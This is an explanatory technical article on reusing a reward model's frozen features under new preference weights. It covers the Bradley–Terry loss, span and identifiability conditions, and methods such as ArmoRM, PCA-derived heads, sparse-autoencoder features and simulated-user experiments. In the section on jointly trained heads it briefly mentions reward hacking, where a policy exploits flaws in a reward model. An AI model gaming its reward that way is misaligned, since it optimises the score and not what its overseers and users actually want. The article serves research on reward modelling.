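# Reusing a reward model's learned features under new preference weights

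## What does it mean to reuse a reward model's features?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system, most often a language model. Developers train it on preferences, which they collect by having a person, or a program standing in for one, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the network until its scores match these picks as closely as possible. Developers then use the scores to train the language model towards high-scoring responses, or they have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest score.

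People disagree about what makes a response better, and a single score averages over their disagreement. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer will always give the other 49% the answer they like less. The better response can also depend on the application. A homework tutor for children and a reference tool for toxicologists plausibly need different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness.

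Training a separate reward model for each balance between helpfulness and harmlessness takes new comparisons and a new training run. There may be an easier way. A reward model's last step is to compute the score from a list of numbers that describe the response. If those numbers already represent helpfulness and harmlessness separately, a new balance only requires weighting them differently, and the rest of the network can stay as it is.

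### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

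The reward model's training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 1 adds about 0.31 to the sum, and a pair in which it trails by 1 adds about 1.31, so the pairs that the network currently gets wrong have the most influence on how its parameters change.

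The formula depends only on differences in reward. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 0.76 means nothing by itself. Scale does matter, because doubling every score makes the predicted choices more lopsided, even though the ranking of responses stays the same.

### Features, weights and the head

In the default design that Lambert describes, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer to its final hidden state, the vector of numbers that the model has computed by the time it reaches the last token of the response. That vector holds the reward features, φ(x, y). The layer that turns it into a score is the reward head. A linear head takes a weighted sum:

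r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The preference weights w₁ to w_d set how much each feature counts. Only this last step has to be linear, so the features can be as complicated a function of the text as a large network can compute. Reusing the features means holding φ fixed ("frozen") and replacing w.

Recent systems implement this scheme differently. *PerSPL* (2026) takes 4,096 numbers per response from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and leaves them unchanged. It learns a smaller set of linear combinations of those numbers, which all users share, and fits only the weights on these combinations for a new user. *FaST* (2025) uses a separate frozen reward model for each feature and learns only the user's weights on those models.

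The method of Barreto and colleagues learns features from raters' choices alone, so no rater has to explain a choice. Each feature may correspond to some criterion that people use, but nobody has labelled it. A feature vector with separate entries for helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore a simplification, though it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### One pair of responses under two sets of weights

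Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Response A gives full, practical instructions but doesn't mention the hazards. Response B is vaguer and more careful. The reward model has two features, and a developer considers two sets of weights, written as (helpfulness, harmlessness).

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with w = (0.8, 0.2) | Score with w = (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
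| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

With weights (0.8, 0.2), A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and beats B by 0.2. With weights (0.4, 0.6), B wins by the same margin, even though the features are unchanged. The Bradley–Terry probability that a rater picks A is σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55 under the helpfulness-heavy weights and σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45 under the others.

The features of A minus those of B are (0.4, −0.6), so A scores higher than B whenever 0.4w₁ is larger than 0.6w₂. If the weights sum to 1, the ranking flips at (0.6, 0.4), where both responses score 0.62. A response that is worse than A on both features scores lower than A under every pair of positive weights, so that ranking never flips.

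Although the ranking reversed, the probabilities hardly changed. Weights of (8, 2) and (4, 6) would give the same two rankings, but with probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12 for A. The proportions between the weights determine which response ranks first, and their overall size determines how consistently a rater should choose it. The size can be ignored if only the ranking matters, but anyone estimating weights from people's choices has to fit it too.

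### Three things that "without retraining" can mean

The phrase covers three different achievements, and it pays to ask which one a given result is about.

A developer who wants a more cautious system can set the weights by hand, for example by changing (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). This takes no data, but the developer has to know what the features mean.

**Estimating the weights from a few comparisons.** In adaptation, a new user compares some pairs of responses, and a program minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, but adjusts only w, a short list of numbers, and leaves the network unchanged. For each pair the loss is −log σ(w·(φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected))), which is ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. If the program starts from weights of zero and the user picks B over A, the first step moves w in the direction (−0.4, 0.6), which lowers the weight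 on helpfulness and raises the weight on harmlessness. One such pair gives information about w only along that direction, so the program also needs pairs that differ in other ways. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and Barreto and colleagues give this as a main reason for choosing a linear head.

**Changing behaviour without optimising again.** A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, it is the distribution over the next token or over whole responses. Normally, a developer who changes the reward has to optimise the policy again. Several methods try to avoid this. One of them, successor features, stores the expected future features of existing policies. *PAD* (2024) steers a language model towards a user's preferences during generation, without training a new policy.

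Setting weights by hand and adaptation both change the score, but what the user reads changes only with a new policy or a new way of selecting from the old one. Barreto and colleagues expect that once a few comparisons have produced a user's w, a method for building policies on the fly could use it to return a specialised language model immediately. This is a proposal, and their own experiment on behaviour only selects among responses that other models had already written.

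### Why a better score may not bring better behaviour

The gap between score and behaviour exists because every method of using a reward starts from an existing language model. In RLHF, this model is called the reference policy. The optimiser increases the expected reward minus a penalty, λ·KL(policy ‖ reference policy). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, so a larger λ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. A simpler method, best-of-n selection, samples n responses from the existing policy and outputs the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the language model's parameters.

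In the wasps' nest example, suppose the reference policy writes something like A 99 times in 100 and something like B once. The developer switches the weights to (0.4, 0.6), and the reward model now correctly ranks B first. With best-of-16 selection, the chance that the samples include at least one B is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases the user still gets A, even though the reward model scores both responses correctly under the new weights.

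Further training of the policy runs into a related difficulty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reward rises slowly during training when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are among responses that the current policy is likely to produce, and the paper's lower bound on the training time needed grows with the inverse cube root of this variance. In the example the variance is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2², or about 0.0004, against 0.01 for a policy that writes A and B equally often. The paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to far slower progress than a quite inaccurate one. This second proof assumes a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable parameter, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters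 support the same conclusion. New weights can therefore be exactly right for a user and still provide a poor training signal for a given language model.

The size of the gap in practice depends on how developers use the score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of picking the correct response out of four, then used each model for best-of-16 selection on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark accuracy correlated with the quality of the selected responses at 0.87. They also trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that the benchmark predicted policy quality much less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy often did badly despite high scores.

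Downstream results seem even harder to predict for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on a benchmark with how they rank by downstream results. For its own benchmark, the rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. For the two older personalised benchmarks it compares, the correlations are 0.14 or below. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.87, since the tasks and the type of correlation differ. But fitting a reward to a particular person is one of the main reasons to want new weights, and for that purpose high benchmark accuracy seems to be only weak evidence that responses will improve.

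Accuracy is still the easiest thing for researchers to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation as one benefit of separating reward learning from policy training. Such an evaluation can show that new weights predict a user's choices, but not that a language model will act on those weights.

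### What the new score itself depends on

Even the transfer of a score, leaving behaviour aside, requires three conditions.

The features must capture the distinctions that the new preferences depend on. If two responses have identical feature vectors, they get the same score under every w, so reweighting cannot recover a distinction that φ has lost. For example, if a reward model's features contain no information about harmlessness, new weights cannot make it score responses for harmlessness.

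The head must be linear, or nearly so. When the score is w·φ, a developer can replace the weights w without changing the features φ. When the head is nonlinear, such as a small neural network or the minimum of several features, the influence of one feature depends on the values of the others, and there may be no single w to replace.

The labels must be clean enough to estimate the weights, unless someone sets the weights by hand. Under weights of (0.8, 0.2), the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater will choose B over A 45% of the time, even though A scores higher. Around 400 independent labels on that one pair would be needed to put A's 55% share two standard errors above 50%. Pairs with larger gaps in reward are far more informative, and Barreto and colleagues find that about 30 comparisons are enough to adapt to a new simulated user. However, their simulated users always chose the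 response with the higher true score. Real raters also misread, tire and change their minds, and this noise increases the number of comparisons needed.

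## What must the features contain for new weights to work?

New weights can only recombine the existing features, so a developer needs to know which rewards those features can express before freezing φ and replacing w. With a linear head, those rewards are the linear combinations of the features.

### The span condition

Suppose a new user's true reward is r*(x, y). A linear head can produce only weighted sums of the features, so new weights recover r* exactly when some w satisfies

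r*(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) + c(x)

for every prompt and response. The weighted sums of the features make up their span, hence the name span condition. The term c(x) can be any function of the prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the term cancels.

If no such w exists, let w* be the weights that come closest in mean squared error, leaving c(x) aside. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the standard least-squares solution, w* = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr*], where E is an average over the data. What remains is the residual:

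ε(x, y) = r*(x, y) − w*·φ(x, y).

The residual satisfies E[φε] = 0, so no reweighting can absorb any more of it. New preference data cannot remove it either, because with frozen features the data change only the estimate of w. A thousand extra comparisons bring that estimate closer to the best available weights, and the best available weights still miss ε. (Adaptation minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, not squared error, so it may settle on slightly different weights, but their squared error can't be lower.)

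The residual can also distort the fitted weights. Suppose a user values helpfulness and brevity equally, and the reward model has features for helpfulness and harmlessness but none for brevity. If brevity is unrelated to both features, the fit gives helpfulness its proper weight of 1 and misses brevity. But helpful answers tend to be longer. If brevity falls by 0.5 on average for each unit of helpfulness, the best fit lowers the weight on helpfulness to 0.5, because low helpfulness partly predicts brevity, even though the user values helpfulness as much as before.

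We can estimate how much the residual worsens behaviour from a formula that Ollivier derives for policies that a large KL penalty keeps close to the reference policy. In the simplest case, where the only action is to write one whole response, the best achievable gain in reward, net of the penalty, is about Var(r*)/2λ, and the residual reduces that gain by about Var(ε)/2λ. Both variances are over the responses that the reference policy writes to the same prompt. The residual therefore reduces the gain only if it differs between those responses, and it can then eliminate the whole gain.

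### How training on one score can merge different responses

Suppose two responses have true (helpfulness, harmlessness) features of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Under equal weights of (0.5, 0.5), both score 0.5. A reward model that learns only from this overall score can predict it correctly without distinguishing the two responses, so it may give both the same feature vector.

Now the developer switches to weights of (0.8, 0.2). The responses should score 0.74 and 0.26. But once their feature vectors are identical, no new head can separate them, not even a nonlinear one. With h for helpfulness and m for harmlessness, the new reward is

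0.8h + 0.2m = 0.5(h + m) + 0.3(h − m).

The model has kept h + m but lost h − m. The missing term adds 0.24 to one response's reward and subtracts 0.24 from the other's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user with these weights would choose the first response 62% of the time, but every new head on the merged features predicts 50%.

The training rule shows why this can happen. For a pair in which the model gives the chosen response probability p, a gradient step moves that response's features in the direction (1 − p)w. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the step raises both features equally and leaves h − m unchanged. So the loss trains the network neither to represent h − m nor to erase it.

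### Do pretrained models keep the distinction anyway?

The main reply to the merging argument is that reward models usually start from a language model trained to predict enormous amounts of text, and predicting a reckless answer requires different internal features from predicting a timid one. Preference training then adjusts a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers, but the score uses only a single direction, so much of the information in the other directions could survive. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) supports this for models that process images and text, where a linear head on frozen pretrained features was enough for strong reward modelling.

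Researchers can test whether a reward model has kept a particular distinction by using a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features to predict some attribute of the response. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for six attributes, with about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled training examples each. In telling harmful from harmless responses, the probe reached 90.9% accuracy with the features of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B but only 54.5% with those of UltraRM-13B. UltraRM-13B did better on helpfulness, however, at 74.5% against 71.1%.

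A much smaller model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored 54.5% on harmlessness. Identical scores for two unrelated models suggest that both probes may have put every response in the larger class, in which case they found no usable information about harmlessness. Some of the good scores may have the same problem, since five reward models all scored 90.9% on complexity. The experiment also can't show whether preference training removed the information, because Huo and colleagues' baseline models had been through reward-model training too.

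In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on what fine-tuning does. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a 1-billion-parameter "teacher" model's preference labels for HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, then tested it on a different helpfulness dataset without further training. With ordinary training, the larger model scored 1.7 percentage points above its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 1.5 points above it on the new dataset. When they added a penalty for moving the model's hidden states away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, the leads rose to 3.6 and 8.2 points.

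That is what one would expect if fine-tuning on a single source of preferences damages features that other preferences need. But the evidence is indirect, because the test kept the old head instead of fitting new weights. Even with the penalty, a Qwen model trained on the same data stayed 2.6 points below its teacher on the new dataset. Le and colleagues note that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles and annotators all at once, and they don't claim that drifting features are the only cause.

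I don't think these results settle the matter either way, and a developer should probe for the distinctions that the new weights depend on. For comparison, when Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters, the refitted model did no better than the original.

### What varied raters add

Training on raters with different weights pushes the network to keep features separate. Suppose one rater has weights (0.5, 0.5) and another has (0.8, 0.2). The first rater scores both responses 0.5, while the second scores them 0.74 and 0.26, so the network has to distinguish the responses to fit both raters. A hundred more raters with weights (0.5, 0.5) would add no information, because they would give the same scores as the first. The two raters' scores for the first response also determine its features, since h + m = 1 and 0.8h + 0.2m =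 0.74 have the single solution h = 0.9, m = 0.1.

In general, if the raters' weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, their scores for a response are Wφ. With d features, these scores determine φ only if W has rank d, meaning that the raters' weights span d dimensions. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) state the corresponding result for regression tasks that share linear features in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*: if the tasks span one dimension too few, the data contain no information about the last feature. The missing dimension doesn't affect a new user whose weights lie within the raters' span, but it may affect other users.

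The spread of the weights matters as well as their rank. Raters with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.49) span two dimensions, but their scores differ by only 0.01(h − m), so an error of 0.01 in that difference becomes an error of 1 in h − m. If the second rater's weights were (0.8, 0.2), the same error would become about 0.03.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also show what good features are worth to a new user. Write D for the number of raw inputs, d for the number of shared features, n₁ for the training examples from all earlier tasks and n₂ for the examples from the new one. With sufficiently diverse tasks, the squared prediction error on the new task is at most about

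Dd²/n₁ + d/n₂,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning the new task from scratch gives about D/n₂. With 4,096 inputs and 8 features, the part that depends on the new user's data is 512 times smaller. The other part comes from errors in the features, and once they are frozen no amount of data from the new user reduces it. These bounds are for numerical outcomes, so the constants won't carry over to comparisons, but the division of the error into two parts should.

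Later theory reaches the same conclusion for features that are nonlinear functions of the input. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) argues that if the training tasks are all similar, they reveal only a small part of the features. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) adds that, in the worst case, a new task depends only on the part of its head outside the span of the training heads, and the training data provide no information about that part.

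### What the data leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons from ideal raters do not determine everything about the features and weights. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if infinite data from it would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. For reuse, the differences between these functions matter only if they affect something the developer wants to do.

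Comparisons cannot uniquely determine the individual features, because for any invertible matrix R, replacing the features φ by Rφ and every user's weights w by (R⁻¹)ᵀw leaves all scores unchanged. For example, a model could store h + m and h − m in place of h and m, and the weights (0.8, 0.2) would become (0.5, 0.3). Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that one can therefore choose R to give a learned feature any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction.

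This problem affects setting weights by hand but not adaptation, which fits weights to the features as they are. A developer who wants more caution may have no "harmlessness weight" to increase if the features were learned from choices alone.

Any such change leaves the span of the features the same. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves a related result for the hidden variables behind people's judgements. When each person's reward is linear in these variables, comparisons from several people identify the ones that matter to everybody, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that no spurious variable influences everybody. If every rater were biased toward long answers, the method would treat length as a legitimate feature.

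The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt but can differ between prompts, so scores on different prompts can't be compared. This doesn't matter when a system only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

**The scale of separately trained heads.** In a Bradley–Terry fit, a head's scale depends on how consistently raters agree, so separately trained heads can have different scales. Suppose a developer trains one head on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels. Raters pick the better response 95% of the time when it is clearly more helpful, which corresponds to a score difference of 3. They pick it only 73% of the time when the improvement in harmlessness is equally clear, which corresponds to a difference of 1. If the developer adds the two scores with equal weights, one such improvement in helpfulness counts as much as three in harmlessness. *Variance-aware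 Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) prove that comparisons no longer determine even this scale once a model also learns how noisy the responses or raters are.

A developer can divide each score by its standard deviation over some pool of responses. Eldagla and colleagues did this when they built simulated users from ten concepts, whose raw scales differed by a factor of five. But the result depends on the pool. If nearly all its responses are harmless, the standard deviation of harmlessness is small, and dividing by it magnifies small differences. "Equal weights" is therefore defined only for a particular set of raters or responses.

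### When features move together

The features may contain a distinction that a user's comparisons never test. Suppose that in every pair the user compares, the more helpful response is also more harmless by the same amount, Δh. Then w·Δφ = (w₁ + w₂)Δh, where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features, and the user's choices depend only on the sum of the weights. The weights (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) therefore fit equally well, but they don't all rank the wasps' nest responses the same way. Those responses differ by (0.4, −0.6), so response A leads by 0.2 under the first set of weights but trails by 0.1 under the second and by 0.4 under the third.

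If two features always differ by the same amount in the user's pairs, the fitting program doesn't warn that the pairs can't distinguish their weights. With the usual penalty on large weights, it gives both features equal weight, which can be mistaken for evidence that the user cares about them equally. Estimating every weight requires the matrix ΣΔφΔφᵀ to have full rank, where Δφ is the difference in features within a pair and the sum is over the user's pairs. If the matrix is nearly singular, the weights can be estimated, but changing a few labels can change them a lot. Adding pairs in which the features conflict fixes this without retraining the features. If the training pairs had the same defect, however, the network may never have learned separate features, and new pairs from one user won't fix that.

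The training data needs both raters who weigh qualities differently and pairs of responses that make them choose between those qualities, because either one reveals little without the other. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* measures the diversity of training tasks as a product of two numbers, one for how well the training heads cover the new head and one for how well the training inputs cover the new inputs.

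Criteria with different names can have nearly the same direction in a reward model's features. Eldagla and colleagues derived directions for eleven concepts in the features of a Skywork reward model and found an effective rank of 3.48, which means the eleven amounted to about three and a half independent directions. The directions for safety and values were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and five concepts related to quality had a combined effective rank of 1.54.

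Directions that look independent can also give similar scores. The correlation between the scores of two weight vectors u and v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the features over actual responses. If some features vary far more than others or move together, u and v can be at right angles and still rank responses alike. Eldagla and colleagues compared Skywork's original head with a direction they had fitted to real people's choices. On the two datasets they used, the cosine between the two directions was 0.01 and 0.05, but the scores correlated at 0.63 and 0.75. To find out whether new weights change anything, a developer has to compare the scores of actual responses.

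## How are reusable features trained, and do they pass controlled tests?

Developers obtain reusable features in three main ways. They name the attributes they want and collect ratings for each, extract directions from an existing model, or learn features from the choices of many raters with different preferences. These methods require different data and differ in how much the developer knows about what each weight means.

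### Heads for named attributes

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores each response on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. The model learns these scores from ratings of single responses. Comparisons would lose information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

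They started from a Llama-3 reward model already trained with the standard Bradley–Terry method, froze it, and computed its final hidden state f(x, y) for every rated response. Then they fitted a matrix V by least squares so that the features φ(x, y) = V f(x, y) predict each response's ratings on 19 attributes. No response was rated on all 19, so the loss skips missing ratings. Since only V is trained, this is linear regression and runs on a CPU.

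The ratings came from eight datasets with different judges. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings came from 200 annotators in the United States and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, so Wang and colleagues kept them as separate attributes. A developer who wants "more helpfulness" therefore has to choose which of the two attributes to give more weight.

ArmoRM's w varies with the prompt. A small network called the gate takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it can give safety more weight for a prompt likely to draw unsafe answers than for a maths problem. The score for any one prompt is still a weighted sum, but a developer who wants a different balance has to bypass the gate or retrain it. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) bypasses the gate, mixes pairs of ArmoRM's attribute scores directly, and trains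 small language models on the mixtures. *ENCORE* (2025), a reward model for safety, avoids the problem by applying one fixed set of weights to its scores for separate safety rules.

Most of the 19 scores rise with length, and non-negative weights cannot subtract that effect. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each score φᵢ with φᵢ − λᵢφ_verbosity, and choose λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correlation may return on responses unlike UltraFeedback's.

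On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the reward model whose frozen features it uses. Its safety score rose from 87.8 to 92.2 and its reasoning score from 86.4 to 97.3, while its chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. So the hidden state of a single-score reward model contained a good deal of information that its original head did not use. However, Wang and colleagues needed several hundred thousand ratings to fit the attributes and roughly a million comparisons to train the gate. RewardBench checks agreement with one fixed set of judgements, so these scores don't measure how well the features serve a user with different weights.

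Training on attribute ratings cannot restore a distinction that the network lost before it was frozen. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead train a head for comparisons and a head for attribute ratings at the same time, and let both losses adjust the shared network. If two responses have equal overall scores but different attribute ratings, the rating loss penalises the network for giving them the same features. In best-of-n selection, adding a separately trained attribute model to an ordinary reward model made the results worse, while the jointly trained model beat all the alternatives. The researchers tested overall accuracy and resistance to reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, but did not fit new weights for new users.

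### Directions extracted from an existing model

Attribute ratings are expensive, and they cover only the attributes that somebody thought to name. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, avoid them with Decomposed Reward Models. They run a frozen model on about 550,000 compared pairs and record the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses:

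zᵢ = f(xᵢ, chosen) − f(xᵢ, rejected).

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Each direction serves as a linear head. Together the directions span the same space as the original hidden state, which has 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions, so PCA adds no information to what the frozen model already had. PCA is useful because it ranks the directions, which lets Luo and colleagues keep only the top 100 heads.

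The directions describe how responses differ and depend little on what people prefer. If every rater had made the opposite choice, every zᵢ would change sign and PCA would return the same directions. A new user's preferences enter through a few comparisons, which are used to weight the heads. Each head's weight is proportional to e^(−L), where L is its average Bradley–Terry loss on those comparisons. A head that correctly predicts every choice with certainty has a loss of 0, and a head that gives every pair 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the first gets only twice the weight of the second. The rule therefore mainly suppresses heads that are confidently wrong.

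Luo and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, with 15 comparisons per category, and on RPR, with 5 per category. RPR is a dataset of preferences for qualities such as humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. As a control, they applied the same rule to 100 random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, for the control, shows the better of their two kinds of random direction.

| Frozen reward model | Benchmark | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 PCA heads |
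|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma, 2B | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

For the smaller model, random directions produced about 70% of the improvement, so much of the gain seems to come from having many different heads to choose between, with PCA supplying the rest. The network stayed frozen in both cases, so the information was already in its hidden state. The "users" in this test are benchmark categories, which are probably more uniform than a person's preferences.

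PCA directions have no names, and Luo and colleagues did not inspect all of them. Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to name. This network learns to reconstruct a hidden state as accurately as possible from a few active features out of a very large set. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use one in their reward model, SARM. They train the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, discard the later layers, and put a linear head on the sparse features. The autoencoder turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The researchers then train the head and the earlier layers on ordinary comparisons, and GPT-4o describes each feature from texts that activate it. For example, one feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to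 harmful advice.

To test reweighting, researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards rose for the correct responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 and hardly changed for everything else, including the incorrect responses to the same prompts. This directly demonstrates setting a weight by hand. But changing a weight can only affect responses that activate the feature, so the test mainly confirms that the feature is selective. It doesn't measure whether the new ranking matches anyone's preferences.

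The sparse features didn't reduce overall accuracy. A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5 for ArmoRM and 68.4 for a version of SARM with a randomly initialised encoder. SARM requires a new reward model, but *SteerRM* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to existing reward models without retraining them. It finds the features that respond to formatting and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response.

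### Features learned from raters who disagree

PCA finds what varies between responses, which people may not care about. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues learns its features from people's choices, so its training data must show which choices came from the same person. Each training example contains an anonymous rater ID h, a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label z, which is 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if they chose y′.

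A language model with d outputs in place of its usual last layer computes the features φ(x, y). A matrix W holds one row of d weights for each rater. For each example, the program looks up the rater's row w_h, computes the difference in features Δφ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), and evaluates the loss

−z log σ(w_h·Δφ) − (1 − z) log σ(−w_h·Δφ).

(The equation printed in the paper omits σ, but the loss needs it, since w_h·Δφ can be negative and a negative number has no real logarithm.)

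Training adjusts φ and W together. Each example changes the shared features but only its own rater's row of W, so training on examples from raters with different weights can lead the network to represent qualities separately.

The developer has to choose d, the number of features. With too few, the model cannot represent the raters' differences. With too many, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with features that are of little use to anyone else. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer could add handcrafted features for agreed criteria such as safety, which would give at least some of the weights a known meaning.

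After training, the developer freezes φ and fits a new user's w by logistic regression, minimising

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−w·Δᵢ)),

where Δᵢ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. This loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Its curvature in any direction v is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·Δᵢ)², where pᵢ = σ(w·Δᵢ), and no term of that sum can be negative.

Training the features and weights jointly isn't a convex problem, because the score multiplies one by the other. With a single feature, a weight of 1 and a feature difference of 1 give the same score as −1 and −1. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0 and the loss is higher than at either one.

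Convexity doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Ten comparisons cannot determine 32 weights. If some w ranks all ten pairs correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further, so no finite w minimizes the loss. The result then depends on where the program starts and when it stops, unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights.

Two systems proposed at about the same time, LoRe and PReF, share this architecture.

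### A test with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. They took prompts and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, with 60,829 examples for training and 985 for testing, and used a program to measure 13 properties of each response. Some properties depend only on the characters in the text, such as its length or proportion of vowels. Others depend on grammar, such as the proportion of adverbs, or on meaning, such as the proportion of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt.

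A simulated user likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each of 13 properties, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. By default, a user likes each property with probability 0.7. The user adds up each response's 13 property values with these signs and always chooses the response with the higher total. The reward model, built on Gemma 1.1 2B, learned only from the choices of 60 raters and was never given the property values. Barreto and colleagues then adapted it to 500 held-out users.

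With 32 learned features, accuracy on a new user's choices was 54.8% after one comparison, 58.9% after 5, 70.5% after 10, 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. The confidence interval for the 30-comparison figure is wide, about 8 points either way. An ordinary reward model, trained on the same raters without their IDs and not adapted to the new user, was right 62.6% of the time, a level the learned features passed between 5 and 10 comparisons.

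Accuracy on new users also rose with the number of training raters, which Barreto and colleagues varied from 20 to 100. When they made users more varied by bringing the chance that a user likes a property closer to 0.5, the ordinary model got worse, but the reward-feature model hardly did if it had at least 32 features. When they drew the raters and the held-out users from different distributions in another run, both models got worse, but the ordinary one did so by much more.

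The model still gets 21% of choices wrong after 90 comparisons. Inconsistent labels cannot be the cause, because the simulated users never make mistakes, and 32 features are more than enough to represent 13 properties. The errors must come from imperfect features or an incomplete fit of the weights. I suspect the features, because the model improves slowly after 30 comparisons.

The main strength of simulated users is that the correct answer is known, so an error can be traced to the method. The experiment shows that a network can learn transferable features from choices alone when preferences are weighted sums of a few shared properties. Because every simulated user was designed with preferences of this form, the experiment cannot show that human preferences have it too.

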